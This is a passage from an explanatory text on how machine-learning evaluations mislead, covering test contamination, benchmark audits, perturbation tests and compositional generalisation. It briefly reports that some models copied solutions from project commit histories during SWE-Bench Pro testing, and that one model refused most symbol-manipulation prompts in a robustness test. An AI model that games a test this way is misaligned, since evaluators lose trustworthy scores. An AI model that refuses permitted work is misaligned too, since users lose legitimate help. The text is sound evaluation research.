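The effect can be large in a small test. If 20 variants all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 87 per cent on 100 test cases by luck alone, and the developer will report that score. On 10,000 cases, the best would score under 81 per cent. Real variants tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect.

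Van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured what happens when developers use the test set to choose hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. Developers should choose them with a validation set, a separate group of held-out cases. Across two image tasks and three language tasks, choosing them on the test set raised scores, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise. In many cases it led to exactly the same model as using the validation set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. These results are more reassuring for large public benchmarks than for a test of 100 expert labels, where chance affects scores much more.

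The standard remedy is to keep a second test and use it once. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, shows entrants a public ranking on one set of cases during the contest, then determines the final ranking on a separate set used only once (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019). A project with few labels can make its choices by cross-validation on the training cases and use the test only at the end.

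### When the test leaks into training

Contamination is worse than repeated use, because the model can then store the answers themselves. Write *a* for the model's accuracy on items it has not seen, *c* for the share of the test that has leaked, and *m* for its accuracy on leaked items. If the leaked items are otherwise no easier than the rest, the score is

$$s=(1-c)\,a+c\,m$$

If the model remembers every leaked answer, *m* is 1 and the score rises by *c*(1 − *a*). When 30 per cent of the test has leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent scores 72 per cent, which puts it above a model that scores 70 per cent without leaked answers. Weak models gain the most because they have more wrong answers to replace, so contamination can reverse a ranking that noisy labels would have preserved.

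*c* is hard to find because companies seldom publish their pretraining data, so outsiders look for indirect signs. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8 per cent of questions for which the search results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They flagged six of the nine philosophy questions (66.7 per cent), but with so few questions the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 88 per cent. A question's presence on the web also doesn't prove that a model trained on it, let alone memorised it.

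Their other probe tests memory more directly. They hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked six models to write it out. Knowing the subject helps little, since a question can have many wrong answers. On average, the models produced an exact match 14.2 per cent of the time, with a range from 0 to 21.4 per cent. This is a sign of contamination, but it doesn't measure *c*, because some wrong options can be guessed, such as the missing number in a regular series.

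### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023 and built from real bug reports and change requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes the project's own tests, which it never sees. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified. For the next eighteen months AI companies quoted scores on it in their launch announcements.

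OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems.

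- In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.
- Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

Together these come to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them legitimately, the highest possible score without cheating would be 83.6 per cent, barely above the record at the time. The auditors chose problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the other 362 problems.

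These flaws also helped to expose contamination, since a model that passes a test despite a missing detail must have got that detail from somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was probably introduced around version 4.1 of the software, which is in the public release notes. Mistakes in expert ratings can expose contamination in a similar way, because a model that repeats a rater's obvious mistake has probably seen the rating.

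To test for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task's identifier, description, original human fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other models to reveal any details of the task they had memorised, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them in its questions, a second judge checked the apparent successes for leaks.

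All three models reproduced part of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 got a fragment of one task description and returned the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the fragment didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier and gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. This is the strongest evidence of memorisation, because a model can't work out a fix from an identifier alone.

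The evidence shows that some of the passes came from memory, but OpenAI did not estimate how much of the benchmark each model had stored. *c* therefore remains unknown, and nobody can correct the old scores.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, though less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But the best score on the public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

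On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each one, before a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones, or 34.1 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI put the share at about 30 per cent and retracted its recommendation.

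Some faults were the familiar ones, but the auditors also found tests so loose that incomplete fixes passed. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks passes 587, but on the lower count of faults only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of its passes came on broken tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes. Those answers leaked during the test, so cleaning the training data would not have prevented the copying.

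Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions about SWE-Bench Pro without identifying the tasks it judged broken, so others can't rescore their models on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail covering what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the builders handled leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. That seems a modest demand, and a project with 100 test cases can meet it in an afternoon.

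Other remedies aim to keep the answers out of training. Test builders can put the test behind a password, mark it with a distinctive string so that developers can filter it out of training data, or write new items after a model's training has finished. They can also alter known items so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. Public mathematics tests need the same care, because contamination has confounded some studies of reinforcement learning.

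### Do private tests last longer?

If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks wear out, secret ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, checked this among other things. They examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the uncertainty of that gap:

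$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the top five are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and larger tests took longer to saturate. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. They treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90 per cent on a benchmark of 2,500 items and the fifth-best scores 87, the index is 0.80 with 50 effective items, which counts as saturated, but almost zero with all 2,500. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed between the two methods, so comparisons between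 benchmarks are more trustworthy than the count of saturated ones.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they warn builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would also include no saturated ones about 6 times in 100. The finding is also about whether top models' scores bunch together, which may happen because the models have all mastered the task. The reason to keep a small expert test private is to keep its answers out of training, and the finding doesn't show that privacy fails to do this.

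### Rankings hold up better than scores

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. He defends them in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put theirs on the internet and used them thousands of times. Hardt thinks benchmarks worked anyway because the ranking of models carries over to other data, even though their accuracies don't. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in every other way. When they trained the well-known image models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as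 on ImageNet.

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites another such experiment, in which a team built new test sets for ImageNet in 2019. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark may guide developers well without showing that a system is ready to use.

Hardt thinks that language models have made even the ranking of models on a held-out test less reliable. The image models all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different and mostly unknown collections, so one model may score higher only because its training data suited the test better. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. A team with a few hundred expert labels can do this easily, since it plans to fine-tune on them anyway.

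He is less hopeful about saving experts' time by using models to mark the test. Statistical methods can use a few expert labels to correct a model judge's bias. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A test that needs 400 labels to reach the desired precision would still need at least 200.

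The number of labels to buy therefore depends on the decision. A team choosing between two judge models needs to know only which is better, and can find out by testing both on the same modest set of cases. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know its error rate among the hospital's own patients, which requires new labels for the hospital's own scans.

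## Does the answer survive when the case is changed?

A perturbation test can catch shortcuts that a held-out test misses. The tester takes a case with a known answer, alters it, and checks whether the model responds as it should.

There are two kinds of perturbation test. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a text, translating it or swapping the names in it, and the model should keep its answer. Changing the numbers in a maths problem also counts as an invariance test, because it changes the final figure but not the method. A sensitivity test makes a small change that alters the correct answer, and the model's answer should change to match.

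### Why one kind of test is not enough

Suppose a judge model has learned to score objections by the share of the reasons they refute. The library plan from earlier rests on two equally important reasons, cheap land and nearby children, so an objection that refutes only the first scores 0.5.

| Version | Correct score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The objection in other words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
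| The plan adds that either reason would be enough by itself | 0 | 0.5 |
| The plan adds that it fails unless both reasons hold | 1 | 0.5 |

The model would pass any rewording of the case, because its rule doesn't depend on the wording, but it fails when a short addition changes how much the plan depends on the refuted reason.

Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough on their own. A model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test, and if the labels are yes or no, a model that starts with the right answer and switches after every edit, however trivial, passes every sensitivity test.

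In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also write sensitivity tests for it. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test case, usually with a different correct answer. For example, the remark that school uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate counts against the claim that uniforms should be worn, but supports the claim if "worn" is changed to "banned". Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25 per cent lower on them than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 altered cases.

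They also measured consistency, which counts a set as passed only if the model gets every case in it right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80 per cent of cases right would pass only 41 per cent of sets of four (0.8⁴).

For invariance tests, counting changed answers is better than comparing accuracy before and after the edit. *perturber* (2026) swapped a word for one that people often confuse with it. About fifty answers changed on each model, but overall accuracy stayed almost the same because some correct answers became wrong and some wrong ones became correct by accident.

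### Right method, wrong problem

Models can stay accurate when the original method still solves an altered problem, but become less accurate when it doesn't. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from a benchmark of American school competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each, both with new answers. The simple edit left the original method usable, while the hard edit changed about as little text but made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini got 94.3 per cent of the originals right, 95.0 per cent of the simple edits and 78.5 per cent of the hard ones.

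In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 runs of three seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit in the middle of the three, which happens in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

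The hard edits also make the problems more difficult, so memorised methods can't explain the whole 16-point drop. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's to memorisation, but the small sample makes this a rough estimate. These models are old now, but *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports a similar failure with logic problems. When a small edit changed the correct answer, all but one of the models tested still sometimes gave the original answer.

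### Knights and knaves

Perturbation tests are easiest when a program can work out the new answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles in which every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ben can't be telling the truth, because Ann would then be a knight who had lied about him. So Ben is the knave and Ann is the knight. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", the solution reverses. Ann can't be the knight, because Ben would then be a knave telling the truth, so Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight.

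Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on puzzles with two to eight characters, using 1,000 training puzzles for most sizes. They then altered the puzzles in six ways. Two changed the logic, by replacing either a whole statement or one part of it, and always led to a different solution. The other four changed the language by giving the characters unusual names, renaming the two roles, reordering the statements, or swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

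They combined the results into a score called LiMem:

$$\text{LiMem}=\text{Acc}\times(1-\text{CR})$$

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves as written, and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90), or 0.5. Unlike Feldman's memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without an example, LiMem can be computed from one trained model.

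A weakness of LiMem is that ordinary unreliability looks like memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing, and solves each original or altered puzzle with independent probability *p*, has an expected LiMem of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters, which is too high for chance alone if the altered puzzles are no harder. Their LiMem scores were also generally higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, as one would expect if they had memorised some of the training puzzles.

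Changes to the logic caused more failures than most changes to the language. The exception was swapping the roles so that knights lie, which reduced accuracy to almost zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and so disregard the new definition. That association would come from pretraining, so this failure is probably weak evidence about whether the models memorised the puzzles.

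As training went on, LiMem rose, but the share of solved training puzzles that failed after a change went down. Invented figures for 100 training puzzles show how both can happen:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved as written | 20 | 100 |
| Still solved after the change | 4 | 50 |
| Share of solved puzzles that fail | 80% | 50% |
| LiMem | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The late model has memorised more puzzles, but it also solves many more that it can still solve after they are changed. Other results confirm that training improved generalisation. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-character puzzles, without any worked reasoning, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new ones, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, perhaps because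 the other characters still had the right roles.

So a high LiMem is no reason to discard a model. A developer should count the altered puzzles the model solves as well as those it fails.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, probably the best-known perturbation test of language models, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

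Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of adding an irrelevant remark to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. They hypothesised that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

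Critics soon questioned the statistics. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* compared each model's scores separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. With only 100 original problems, chance can easily move a score by several points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in eight.

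The new versions also had larger numbers. One original problem involved 62 toys, while its template drew the total from between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers, even when they choose the right steps. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They found only two models for which there was no better explanation than copying patterns from training.

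ICLR Blogposts still found that the irrelevant remarks caused a significant drop in every model's accuracy. The objection is that such remarks may not be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun with 2026 models, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a supposedly irrelevant remark for each of 945 problems, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the calculation. For example, one remark was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as worth two points instead of three.

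Accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024 when all the remarks were included. When only the 117 were included, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from chance variation. The GPT-4o version was the one current in 2024, so progress since then can't explain why its drop disappeared.

This objection is strong but not conclusive. A language model chose the 117 remarks, and its selection may have been skewed towards remarks that language models easily ignore. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their own remarks, so nobody can check how many were ambiguous. The kiwi problem doesn't seem very ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

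Newer models cope better with some harmless changes than with others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about half for two smaller open models. It fell by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its result is weak evidence about its reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors had a larger effect on GPT-5.4, lowering its accuracy in reasoning mode by nearly 15 points.

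### From familiar to strange chess positions

Instead of altering known cases, researchers can grade new ones by how familiar they are likely to be. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this without access to any model's training data. They compared three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
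- Near positions come from playing ten random legal moves on each side, and don't occur in the database.
- Novel positions have both kings and up to ten random pieces a side on random squares.

Each model had to suggest the best move. A chess engine measured how much worse the move made the position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets, for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

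| Model | Common | Near | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

Novel positions may be harder to play well. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as stronger evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who has learned how a bishop moves should still know it when the pieces are in unusual places. This is good evidence that the models' grasp of the rules depended on familiar positions, though novelty and difficulty are hard to separate even here. A random position can leave the moving side in check, which makes most moves illegal. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in invalid notation, although the overall pattern persisted when the team read the moves in a second notation.

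When GPT-5 was allowed a moderate amount of reasoning, its average loss fell by 65 per cent on novel positions, to 299, and fell to 12 on common ones. The gap between the two shrank from roughly 800 to under 300. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widened the gap in relative terms, because the loss on novel positions went from about 16 times the loss on common ones to about 25 times. That ratio grew mainly because the loss on common positions became so small. The results therefore show a weakness that is serious in models that answer with little reasoning and smaller in a model that reasons for longer.

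### Renaming variables in code

If a model has memorised an item, even a small change may make its performance collapse, whereas a model that has learned the underlying method should get worse only gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea to estimate what they call memorisation advantage, which is how much better a model does on material it has seen than on similar material it hasn't. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For each item they made increasingly strong changes, either paraphrasing the instructions or renaming more and more of the program's variables, and collected three answers at each level. An item's sensitivity is the largest drop in performance between one level and the next:

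$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_j\,(m_j-m_{j+1})$$

Here *m*ⱼ is the average performance at level *j*. If performance goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.5.

Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on one of them, APPS. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the method seems to have detected real exposure. But the data also included another of the benchmarks, CodeContest, and StarCoder's sensitivity didn't stand out in the same way there.

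Two other benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data had low sensitivities. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, scored below 0.1, and Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, scored 0.2 to 0.4. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have generalised from these benchmarks. They also suggest that a model that has seen many copies of an item may tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything general. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since it may mean that a model never learned the task well enough to cope with variations. The measure is therefore better for identifying benchmarks that may have leaked than for ruling out leakage.

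### Who checks the altered cases?

Every perturbation test assumes that the tester knows the correct answer after the change. In physics, a proof can sometimes establish that answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) proves symbolically that each of its edits leaves the answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a language model to check a sample of 100 altered items for each combination of benchmark and type of change.

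Neither method is reliable enough for judgements that only experts can make. A seemingly harmless rewording may remove a qualification that the argument depends on. In the argument dataset, raters also score clarity, so a clumsy paraphrase may deserve a lower rating than the original. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used rewriting and translation to test its judge, and the reliability of such a test depends on the quality of the rewrites.

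A project can save money by asking the expert for a new rating only when a change is meant to alter the rating. For a rewording, the expert can just compare the two texts and say whether the rating should stay the same. At the earlier estimate of $33 to $100 per rating, 50 new ratings would cost about $1,700 to $5,000.

Rewording a case doesn't expose some shortcuts. If a judge rewards length, a paraphrase of the same length won't reveal it. The tester has to test for the suspected shortcut directly, for example by padding a weak critique with empty sentences and checking that its score doesn't rise. This method can only detect shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

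A project can separate memorisation from difficulty by making the same kinds of change to training and held-out cases. If accuracy falls equally on both, the changes probably made the cases harder, or the model has learned a method that is too narrow. If it falls much further on the training cases, the model had probably memorised some of their answers. Huang and colleagues could make a rough version of this comparison because their problems came from both the training and test portions of the public benchmark. On the hard edits, o1-mini lost about 15 points on the training problems and 17 on the test problems. These similar drops don't suggest that it had memorised the training problems in particular, though it may have seen both portions in pretraining.

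Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a model has learned the right method. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can label every possible variation of a case.

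## Can the system combine what it learned in ways no example shows?

A model can pass every perturbation test and still be unable to put two things it knows together. Researchers test for this ability, synthesis, with a compositional split. Every part of every test case appears in training, but the tester keeps some combinations of parts for the test. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the condition in symbols, with *P* for the parts, *R* for the rules that join them and *C* for the combinations:

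$$C_{\text{train}}\cap C_{\text{test}}=\varnothing\qquad P_{\text{test}}\subseteq P_{\text{train}}\qquad R_{\text{test}}\subseteq R_{\text{train}}$$

No combination appears in both the training and test sets, but every part and rule in the test set also appears in training. A model therefore can't pass by recalling whole answers, and unfamiliar words can't explain its failures.

### Four actions and three modifiers

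Suppose a model has to turn commands into actions.

| | alone | left | twice | thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | LTURN WALK | WALK WALK | WALK WALK WALK |
| run | RUN | LTURN RUN | RUN RUN | RUN RUN RUN |
| look | LOOK | LTURN LOOK | LOOK LOOK | LOOK LOOK LOOK |
| jump | JUMP | *test* | *test* | *test* |

The model trains on 13 of the 16 commands. A lookup table gets none of the other three right. A model that copies the most similar stored command might answer "jump twice" with WALK WALK. A model that has learned what each of the seven words does gets all three right.

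The test would be much easier if it held out only "jump twice", because the model would then have seen "jump" with other modifiers. So a score on a compositional split means little unless the reader knows which combinations the tester held out.

### What earlier networks could and couldn't do

The table is a small version of SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tried 180 network designs on it. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best design got 99.8 per cent of them right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands, about 840, still gave 93 per cent accuracy.

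The results were much worse when the held-out commands differed systematically from the training ones. After training on commands needing up to 22 actions, the best design averaged 20.8 per cent accuracy on commands needing 24 to 48. The networks also did very poorly on the test in the table, where "jump" appears in training only by itself.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) found the same pattern in models trained to translate English sentences into logical notation. The training set might contain "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence with "hedgehog" as the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary held-out sentences but 16 to 35 per cent on new combinations. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the notation had a large effect on the scores, so some of that gap was an artefact.

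Better training improved results on the SCAN tests. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a network on many small problems with reshuffled word meanings, so that "jump" might mean LOOK, and gave it a few examples of the current meanings each time. The network solved several of the tests, but not the one with longer outputs. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) reports that another team got perfect scores even on that test by training a network to write out the grammar behind the examples. But both methods need a supply of artificial grammars closely related to the one in the test, and nobody knows how to generate the equivalent for philosophical arguments.

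High scores from this kind of training can also mislead. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a later version that scores 95.2 per cent on its benchmark. Of the benchmark's 200 test grammars, 178 used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training. When the team varied the commands more systematically, accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on two-symbol commands to 64.5 per cent on eight-symbol commands, although all were within the range of lengths used in training. The network could also apply each of two rules correctly and still fail when one had to follow the other.

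Pretrained language models do far better on COGS but not on long SCAN commands. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two 2024 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 81 to 84 per cent on COGS and 12 to 23 per cent on SCAN's length test, depending on the model and the training method. The COGS scores are hard to interpret because pretraining on English exposes a model to many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object, so the split no longer withholds those combinations, at least on the English side.

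### The counting argument

Nobody can build a strict compositional split for a model whose pretraining data is unknown. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using so many possible combinations of skills that the corpus can't contain most of them. It draws *k* skills at random from a list of *N*, adds a random topic, and asks for a short text that shows all the skills. For example, a model might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q".

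The number of possible sets of skills is

$$\binom{N}{k}=\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

With 1,000 skills and *k* = 5, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets. The team estimated that a large public training corpus has at most 50 billion sentences. Even if a different set of five skills began at every sentence, the corpus would cover fewer than one set in 160.

The actual test had only 101 skills, so the team also had to take into account how rare they were. After it removed the 17 most common, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 per cent of short texts and the average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If skills occur independently, the expected number of texts in the corpus with a given set of six skills and a given topic is at most

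$$0.0144^6\times 0.0022\times(5\times10^{10})\approx 0.001$$

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, got full marks more often than recall could explain:

| Skills | Combinations the corpus could contain | GPT-4's full marks | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 7% | 12% | at least 5 in 12 |
| 6 | at most 0.1% | 8% | at least 79 in 80 |

The argument is good, but the data behind it are limited. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and GPT-4 graded its own texts, with spot checks by the team. If they removed the common skills from their original 100 random sets, only about 32 sets of six would have been left, so a success rate of 8 per cent would mean two or three successes. Even two would be hard to explain as recall, because the chance that the corpus contained any one of them was about 1 in 1,000.

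A more serious objection is that a combination may be easy to produce once a model has learned its parts. The texts could have one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so a model could give most skills a sentence each and merge only two. Such a combination is new in that no training text shows it, but producing it takes little more than putting known skills side by side.

### When each step depends on the last

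Combining learned skills is harder when the result of one step feeds into the next, because an early mistake spoils the steps after it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, completes ten steps correctly about 60 per cent of the time and twenty steps about 36 per cent. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented tasks as graphs of dependent steps and found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could perform worse as the graphs became more complex.

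More recent work shows that training can reduce this problem, but that practising the steps separately is rarely enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used tasks such as editing a list, with positions counted from zero. Starting from [1, 2, 3], the model inserts 4 at position 2 to get [1, 2, 4, 3], deletes position 0 to get [2, 4, 3], and inserts 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models trained only on single edits improved on single edits but hardly at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Models trained on sequences for the same number of training steps improved on both.

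Software around the model can also keep each step similar to the model's training examples. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, let a model write programs that cut a long document into pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of the model. After training only on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Much of the combining happens in the program, so the success is due more to the whole system than to the model alone.

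### Teaching a model to compose functions

The cleanest experiment on learning to combine is by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess from the names what they did. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "book" into "bok" and then "bokkob". The reverse order gives "bookkoob" and then "bokob", so the model has to track the order as well as know both functions.

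In the first stage, the team taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model all 25 functions one at a time. In the second, it divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had never seen a function from the test group inside any combination. The team also varied the training to find out what mattered:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
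|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The row for single functions shows that the kind of practice mattered. The model in that row got about 90 per cent of single functions right but still couldn't chain them. RL that included pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent.

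The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players use arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. Models that had learned Countdown's basic steps solved 17 per cent of three-number puzzles before RL on combinations of string functions and 35 per cent after it. A model that had the same RL but hadn't learned the basic steps failed completely. RL seems to have taught the models something general about combining steps, which they could use only with steps they already knew.

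### How many examples of combining does it take?

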